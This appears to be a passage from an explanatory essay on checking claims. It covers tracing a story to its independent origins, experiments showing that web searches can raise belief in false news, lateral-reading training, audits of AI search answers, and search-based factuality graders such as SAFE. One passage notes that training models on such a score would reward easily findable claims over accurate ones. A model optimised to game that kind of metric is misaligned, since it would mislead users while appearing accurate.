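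2. Find the earliest dated appearance of the claim. For a Wikipedia article, use the edit history to find when somebody added the claim, and compare that date with the date of the source cited for it. If the source is newer than the edit, its author may have got the claim from Wikipedia.
3. Look for details that only a first-hand source would have, such as the contractor's name, the cost or a photograph of the work, and check at least one of them in a separate record.
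4. Count the origins instead of the pages.

The third step needs some care, because a model can invent a contractor as easily as a date. A contractor's name is useful if the woman can find the firm in a 1911 trade directory. The "Wilhelm" case shows that even a quotation can contain something the writer looked up elsewhere.

Shared small errors and oddities are good signs of copying. If two pages misspell the engineer's name in the same way, one writer probably copied the other, or both copied a third. Units can also reveal copying. An English-speaking harbour board in 1911 would probably have measured in feet, so if a page says the lighthouse moved 131 feet, that figure may well be a conversion of somebody else's forty metres. Independent accounts of a real event tend to agree on the main point and differ on minor ones, such as whether the work ended in 1911 or early in 1912.

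Suppose her five pages are the travel blog, the list of moved buildings, a tourist office's page, an unsourced article on the town, and a family history site. The blogger links to the list, which relies on the historical society's article. The tourist office has reused two of the blogger's sentences. The family history site has a wage book kept by a man who worked on the move. She therefore has two known origins, the society's article and the wage book, and she doesn't know the origin of the article on the town.

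If each origin has s at 0.6 and f at 0.2, the two multiply the odds by 9, which takes her from 50% to 90%. This is much safer to rely on than the 243 she would get by treating all five pages as independent. She should leave the unsourced article out of the count until she learns where its author got the story. If the society's article turns out to be based on the same wage book, she has only one origin and a ratio of 3.

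### What a date before November 2022 proves

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so a page published before then is unlikely to be AI-generated. Some companies were already selling writing tools based on earlier language models, but few people used them. If two pages date from 2015, a reader can practically rule out that the same model generated the story on both.

If a source predates ChatGPT, a reader can rule out ChatGPT as its origin, but not much else. The "Wilhelm" prank, Elsevier's template reference and the first papers on "vegetative electron microscopy" are all older than ChatGPT. If two writers made the same claim in 2015, one could have copied the other, or both could have repeated a legend.

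A reader also has to check that the text is as old as its date. A publisher can rewrite an old page without changing the date or put a false date on a new one. A copy in a web archive is better evidence because it shows that the text existed by the day the archive saved it. The page may be older, since an archive can take years to find it, and a small site may have no archived copy. A scanned book or newspaper from before 2022 is better still if a library holds the original.

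A later date is only weak evidence against a page, since a new article can rely on a source more than a century old.

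## How well people and AI systems check claims by searching

To decide whether to believe a story, most people type some words into a search engine and read what comes up, without tracing the story to its origin or running a control search. In a series of experiments between late 2019 and late 2021, searching this way made people more likely to believe false news.

### Five experiments on searching for news

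Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested people on new stories, since that is when most people come across them. Each day they took the most popular article of the past 24 hours from each of five groups of news sites: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, and low-quality sites that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or had no clear leaning. In most of the studies, participants saw an article within two or three days of publication and rated its central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as something they could not determine. Fact-checking organisations had rarely covered these stories, so the team paid six professional fact-checkers to rate them and treated the most common rating as correct.

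In the first study, one group was encouraged to search online before judging the articles, and the other was not. The encouragement raised the share of people who rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points. This was a relative increase of 19%, so the share rose from roughly 30% to 36%.

The second study asked the same people to judge an article before and after searching. Of those who had rated a false article as false, 17.6% changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to "false". The third study used the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checkers had time to respond, and the effect was about as large. The fourth covered only articles about COVID-19. The fifth required one group to use Google and recorded the results they saw.

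The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who rated an article as true.

| Study | False articles | True articles, mainstream sites | True articles, low-quality sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +4.5 | +10.5 |
| 2. Same people, before and after | +7.1 | −2.4 (not significant) | +8.1 |
| 3. Same articles, months later | +6.6 | about 0 | +11.5 |
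| 4. COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | about 0 | +8.5 |
| 5. Separate groups, Google required | +10.7 | +9.1 | +23 |

In every study, searching raised belief in true articles from low-quality sites more than it raised belief in false articles, so the searches seem to have provided some information about which stories were true. But searching for a false story should, on average, have lowered belief in it rather than raised it. People apparently took similar coverage as confirmation without allowing for how easily a false story could produce it, which amounts to underestimating f.

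Whether searching does more good than harm depends on what share of the stories are true. In the first study, searching raised belief in true articles of all kinds by 7.2 points, so it would add more correct beliefs than false ones if more than about 44% of the stories were true. In the second study, the gain for true articles was only 2.1 points, so more than about 77% would have to be true. The share may well be above both thresholds for someone who looks up everything she reads, but it is probably much lower for someone who looks up only the stories that seem suspicious.

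The results have some weaknesses. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles that would still have been rated false if one fact-checker had changed their rating, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. The participants also didn't choose which stories to look up, but people in the control group who searched without being asked were more likely to believe false articles too.

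### Why the words of the query matter

Browser data from the fifth study suggest that the harm came from unreliable news sites in the search results. Aslett and colleagues called a site unreliable if it scored below 60 on NewsGuard's 0-to-100 reliability scale. Of the people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in their top ten results, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one.

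People whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites believed false articles more often than people who hadn't searched. Those who saw only very reliable sites believed false articles about as often as people who hadn't searched. This comparison doesn't prove that poor results caused the false beliefs, because people who get poor results may differ in other ways. In the same data, for example, people with lower digital literacy tended to see more unreliable sites.

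They were also more likely to paste in the article's headline or web address. About 9% of queries contained one of these, and 77% of those queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Some of that gap arose because the search returned the original article, but with that article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets write about famines but seldom call them engineered, so people who included that word were searching in a data void, where there are few reliable pages to find.

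Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, analysed the 765 queries that people in this study had made about misleading articles. When people correctly rejected an article, their queries shared fewer words with its headline and returned sites with higher NewsGuard scores, averaging 87 compared with 83 for other people's queries. They also made slightly more queries, 1.8 on average compared with 1.5.

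This has proved hard to turn into useful advice. Elsweiler and colleagues asked 200 people to search for information about a new misleading article, and gave four fifths of them a tip about how to search. Overall, about 59% recognised the article as false and 31% believed it. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the search results. Of those advised to use their own words, 55% recognised the article as false, compared with 60% of those who got no tip. Among those advised to read all the search results, 78% did, but with only about 40 people per group, this could easily be chance. Everyone in the experiment searched, so it can't test the finding that searching itself increases false belief.

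Searchers can also influence the results without copying a headline. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports that narrow queries limited how far people changed their minds after a search. Prompting people to correct for this had little effect, but a search engine that returned broader results helped. So the woman might do better to search for the history of the lighthouse than for "lighthouse moved 1911", even though the narrower query is more likely to find the story.

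The searches in all five experiments predate ChatGPT, so people presumably wrote most of the unreliable pages. Publishers can now fill a data void much more cheaply, and Google often puts an AI-written summary above the results. The 19% figure is therefore not an estimate of the effect today, which could be larger or smaller.

A smaller study found the opposite effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos, searched online, and rated them again. Their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The fourth study by Aslett and colleagues also covered COVID-19, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. The videos may have repeated claims that health agencies had already answered, whereas the articles were only a few days old.

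### Teaching people to look up the source

Media-literacy courses often teach lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. Researchers developed the method by watching professional fact-checkers, who spend little time on an unfamiliar site before opening other pages about whoever runs it.

Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to judge sources. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations for all methods and 0.55 for lateral reading. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person trained in lateral reading does better than about 71% of untrained people.

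Lateral reading's advantage over other methods is uncertain because the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). Results also varied so much that a new study of lateral reading could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one. Across all methods, training had a larger effect on how people searched (0.51) than on how well they judged credibility (0.29), so some people evidently learn to open more pages without getting much better at deciding what to believe.

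*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a German trial from July 2026, compared lateral reading with a method for searching about the claim itself. It tested 2,666 adults on discernment, meaning how well they told trustworthy news from untrustworthy news. Neither method backfired, and both produced small improvements, though some were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, the control group had also improved, and the groups no longer clearly differed.

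These results are compatible with the experiments in which searching increased false belief. Aslett and colleagues mostly measured the effect of a general instruction to search, while the German participants learned a particular strategy. The two kinds of search also have different values of f. Searching for a false story's own words will often find sites that copied it. A newspaper or encyclopedia page describing the record of the site that published the story is more likely to turn up in a search for that site's name, since the page doesn't need to mention the story.

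Another study by the team that ran the five experiments supports this explanation. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* found that giving people information about an article's source improved their ability to tell true news from false, but encouraging them to search increased their belief in both.

Lateral reading works best on sources that other people have written about. If the woman looked up the travel blog that told the lighthouse story, she would probably find only the blog and its social media accounts. She would learn that the blogger isn't a well-known fraud, but she would learn very little about whether the story is true. Asking the blogger where the story came from is more useful for a small source like this.

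### How an AI system answers from a search

Many people now leave the searching to an AI system. A search-grounded answer usually takes five steps:

1. Query: the system turns the question into one or more searches. If the woman asks why engineers moved the lighthouse in 1911, the searches will probably assume that they did.
2. Retrieval: a search tool returns matching pages. A false page gets in at this step, and it may come first if nobody else has written about the subject.
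3. Reading: the system selects passages that seem relevant. A passage can lose the context that would have warned a reader, such as the title of a forum thread asking whether the story is true.
4. Writing: a language model composes an answer from the passages. It may add details from its training or its own guesses.
5. Linking: the system attaches links to the pages it considers relevant, which may not support every statement.

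A system can do all five steps well and still give a false answer if the page it found is false, as probably happened when chatbots described bixonimania. It can also misinterpret a genuine page. For example, when Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, for Williamson's phantom article, it offered a page on a journal's website that only cited the article.

ChatGPT's search retrieved a page containing the title it was looking for, but the system misread a reference to the article as evidence that the article existed. A person who opened the link could have seen that the title was in a reference list, but someone who saw only the answer and a link to a journal's website would have had good reason to believe the answer.

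The paid version, which spends longer reasoning before it answers, sometimes recognised the article as a phantom by finding a social media post that exposed it. But it reached different conclusions when Tay worded the question differently. OpenAI has since released better models, which may get this case right. They still face the problem that each new paper citing a phantom adds another page for a search to find, while perhaps only one page, or none, exposes it. So even a chatbot that never invented a reference could pass on one that somebody else had invented.

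Chatbots can also retrieve articles based on their own earlier answers, which they strongly preferred in Druck and Smith's simulation.

### How accurate the answers are

The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions. The newspaper reported that 85% of the answers were accurate in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

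Over the same period, the answers became harder to check. The Decoder reports that the linked pages failed to confirm 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. Combining these figures with the accuracy rates shows that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%, even though more of the answers were correct in February.

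An answer can count as unsupported even when the linked pages confirm its main point. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes the Times as saying that "ungrounded" answers linked to websites that did not completely support the information given. A summary could give the right year for a lighthouse's move, link to a page that confirms it, and still count as ungrounded because it named an engineer the page didn't mention. Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

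A larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), counted individual claims and found a much lower rate. It collected summaries using 55,393 queries and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims it examined. Both this figure and Oumi's could be right. If a summary makes six claims and each has an 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. This calculation assumes that unsupported claims occur independently, and the two studies used different questions, so it does not establish that their results agree.

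Neither figure measures how often an AI Overview would confirm a false claim. Every SimpleQA question, like every BrowseComp question, has a known answer that somebody found on the web, so the test measures how well a system finds true answers that are available. It doesn't measure whether the system would reject an invented story about a lighthouse. The 91% is therefore better evidence about s than about f. Models may also have learned some of the answers during training, since OpenAI published the questions and answers in 2024.

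Questions that contain a false assumption may be riskier. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, give the example of someone who overhears on a bus that the city council plans new restrictions under a programme called "15-minute cities", and then searches for the term. As with "engineered famine", the phrase a person remembers can affect what the search returns, which here may be a summary that takes its own position.

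The summaries are also less consistent than ordinary search results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google Search, AI Overviews and the Gemini chatbot on 14,212 queries. The AI answers varied more between repeated runs, across types of device and after small edits to the query. A searcher who cites an AI Overview has reason to keep a copy, because someone else entering the same query may get a different answer. The AI answers also drew less on popular and institutional websites. For high-stakes questions, AI Overviews appeared often and sometimes relied on sources with low credibility.

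Tests on news have found more problems. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. This test was stricter than SimpleQA, since an answer could fail for leaving out context or presenting opinion as fact. News also changes quickly, so an assistant can repeat something that was true a month earlier but no longer is. The answers date from mid-2025, and the assistants have changed a good deal since.

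### Automated fact-checkers that search

Developers also use search to grade the accuracy of language models, which means counting findable claims as true. An influential example is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE uses a language model to split a long answer into single facts and rewrite each so that it makes sense alone. It then runs Google searches on each relevant fact and checks whether the results support it.

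SAFE agreed with earlier human ratings on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE also cost far less than human raters. These are good results for answers on well-covered subjects, but a "supported" rating means only that SAFE found the claim in search results.

Suppose a model writes 100 obscure claims, 90 of them true, and a search finds a hit for 30% of the true claims (s = 0.3) and 5% of the false ones (f = 0.05). A checker that counts each hit as support will support 27 true claims and perhaps one false one. Another model repeats 100 popular stories, 50 of them true, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.6. The checker will support 45 of the true stories and 30 of the false ones. The second model scores 75% and the first about 28%, although the first is far more accurate. A developer who trained models to raise this score would reward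 them for saying things that are easy to find.

Some newer evaluations, including both 2026 tests of AI Overviews, check an answer against the pages it cites instead of searching for support anywhere on the web. This prevents an unrelated page from counting as support for a claim, and readers can do the same check themselves. But it measures whether the system reported its sources faithfully, so an AI Overview that accurately summarised a false blog post about the lighthouse would pass. Oumi's test could catch that kind of error because it also compared the answers with known correct ones, which nobody has for most claims that people want to check.

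An automatic checker could label each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. It could then count a claim as false only if a good source contradicts it, and report separately how many claims it couldn't find. This would avoid penalising a model for true claims just because the checker couldn't find them, but the checker could still mark a fabrication as supported if several websites repeated it.

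### Tools that search a curated collection

Some AI research tools avoid much of the contamination on the open web by searching a restricted collection. Tay names Elicit, Consensus and Undermind, which rely on scholarly indexes such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. He cites a 2023 thesis which found that even early tools of this kind did not fabricate references. Such tools still make small errors, such as giving the wrong year, but these usually come from the index's records.

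The tools can insert references from stored records instead of having a model write them, and their indexes don't appear to have citation-only entries. Their absence matters more as the tools begin to follow citations from paper to paper, because a tool that did this in Google Scholar could mistake a citation-only entry for a paper.

A tool can still misread a real paper. Tay notes that software can compare a statement with the passage cited for it, but that no existing method is foolproof.

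A restricted collection also covers less. For research on a common disease, a tool like this can have a high s and a low f. For a story in a county historical society's journal, s may be close to zero, because scholarly indexes often omit such journals. If Elicit finds nothing about the lighthouse, the woman has learned almost nothing about whether it moved.

### How answers change people's judgement

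Even a perfectly accurate fact-checking tool helps only if people use it and believe it. In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025) asked 662 Americans to judge 18 news items. Some participants could press a button up to nine times to reveal whether an item was true. The verdicts came from the fact-checking site Snopes, and participants knew the verdicts were credible.

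People without the button judged 54% of the items correctly, and people with it judged 72% correctly. Those with the button used it on about 40% of the items. If they got all of those right and 54% of the rest, their overall score would be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.54, or 72%, matching the observed score. The button therefore seems to have helped by supplying answers, without making people better at judging the items they didn't check.

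If people accept an AI system's verdicts as readily, they benefit only when the system is more accurate than they are. A tool that was right 90% of the time would have raised these participants' accuracy to about 68%, while one that was right less than 54% of the time would have lowered it. Current AI systems should easily exceed 54% on well-covered claims, but they might not on obscure claims that appear on only one or two unreliable pages.

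The participants in that experiment judged difficult items, and unaided people often do better than they did. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined data from 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that they rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen true story would get a higher rating than a false one about 79% of the time. People were also slightly better at recognising false stories than true ones, so a tool that only makes them more suspicious could easily do harm by lowering their belief in true news.

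People also don't always check when they should. In the experiment with the button, people didn't use it more when they were offered a bonus for correct answers. They used it less on items they had heard of before or thought were easy to judge. So someone who has already seen the lighthouse story on two websites may be less likely to check it, even if one site copied it from the other.

Conversations with AI systems can correct particular false beliefs, but they seem worse at teaching people to judge new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that the conversations reduced belief in false stories but didn't build a lasting ability to tell true from false. A later study in three countries, *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), also found that using a chatbot doesn't reliably teach this kind of skill.

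The three-country study measured discernment in a way that general trust or suspicion can't inflate. Participants rated how truthful and how fake each item seemed on scales from 1 to 5, and the researchers reversed the scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a more accurate judgement. A person who called everything completely true would score 5 on each true item and 1 on each false one, or 3 on average if there were equal numbers of both. The study separately measured whether people would share false claims, because someone can stop believing a story and still pass it on.

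The wording of a question affects users of chatbots as well as search engines. Freeman Magazine, describing research by Leung and Urminsky, reports that ChatGPT's answers to slanted questions often mentioned the opposing view briefly, but users still ended up with stronger beliefs in the direction of their question. An answer can therefore be entirely accurate and still leave the user more confident than the evidence warrants.
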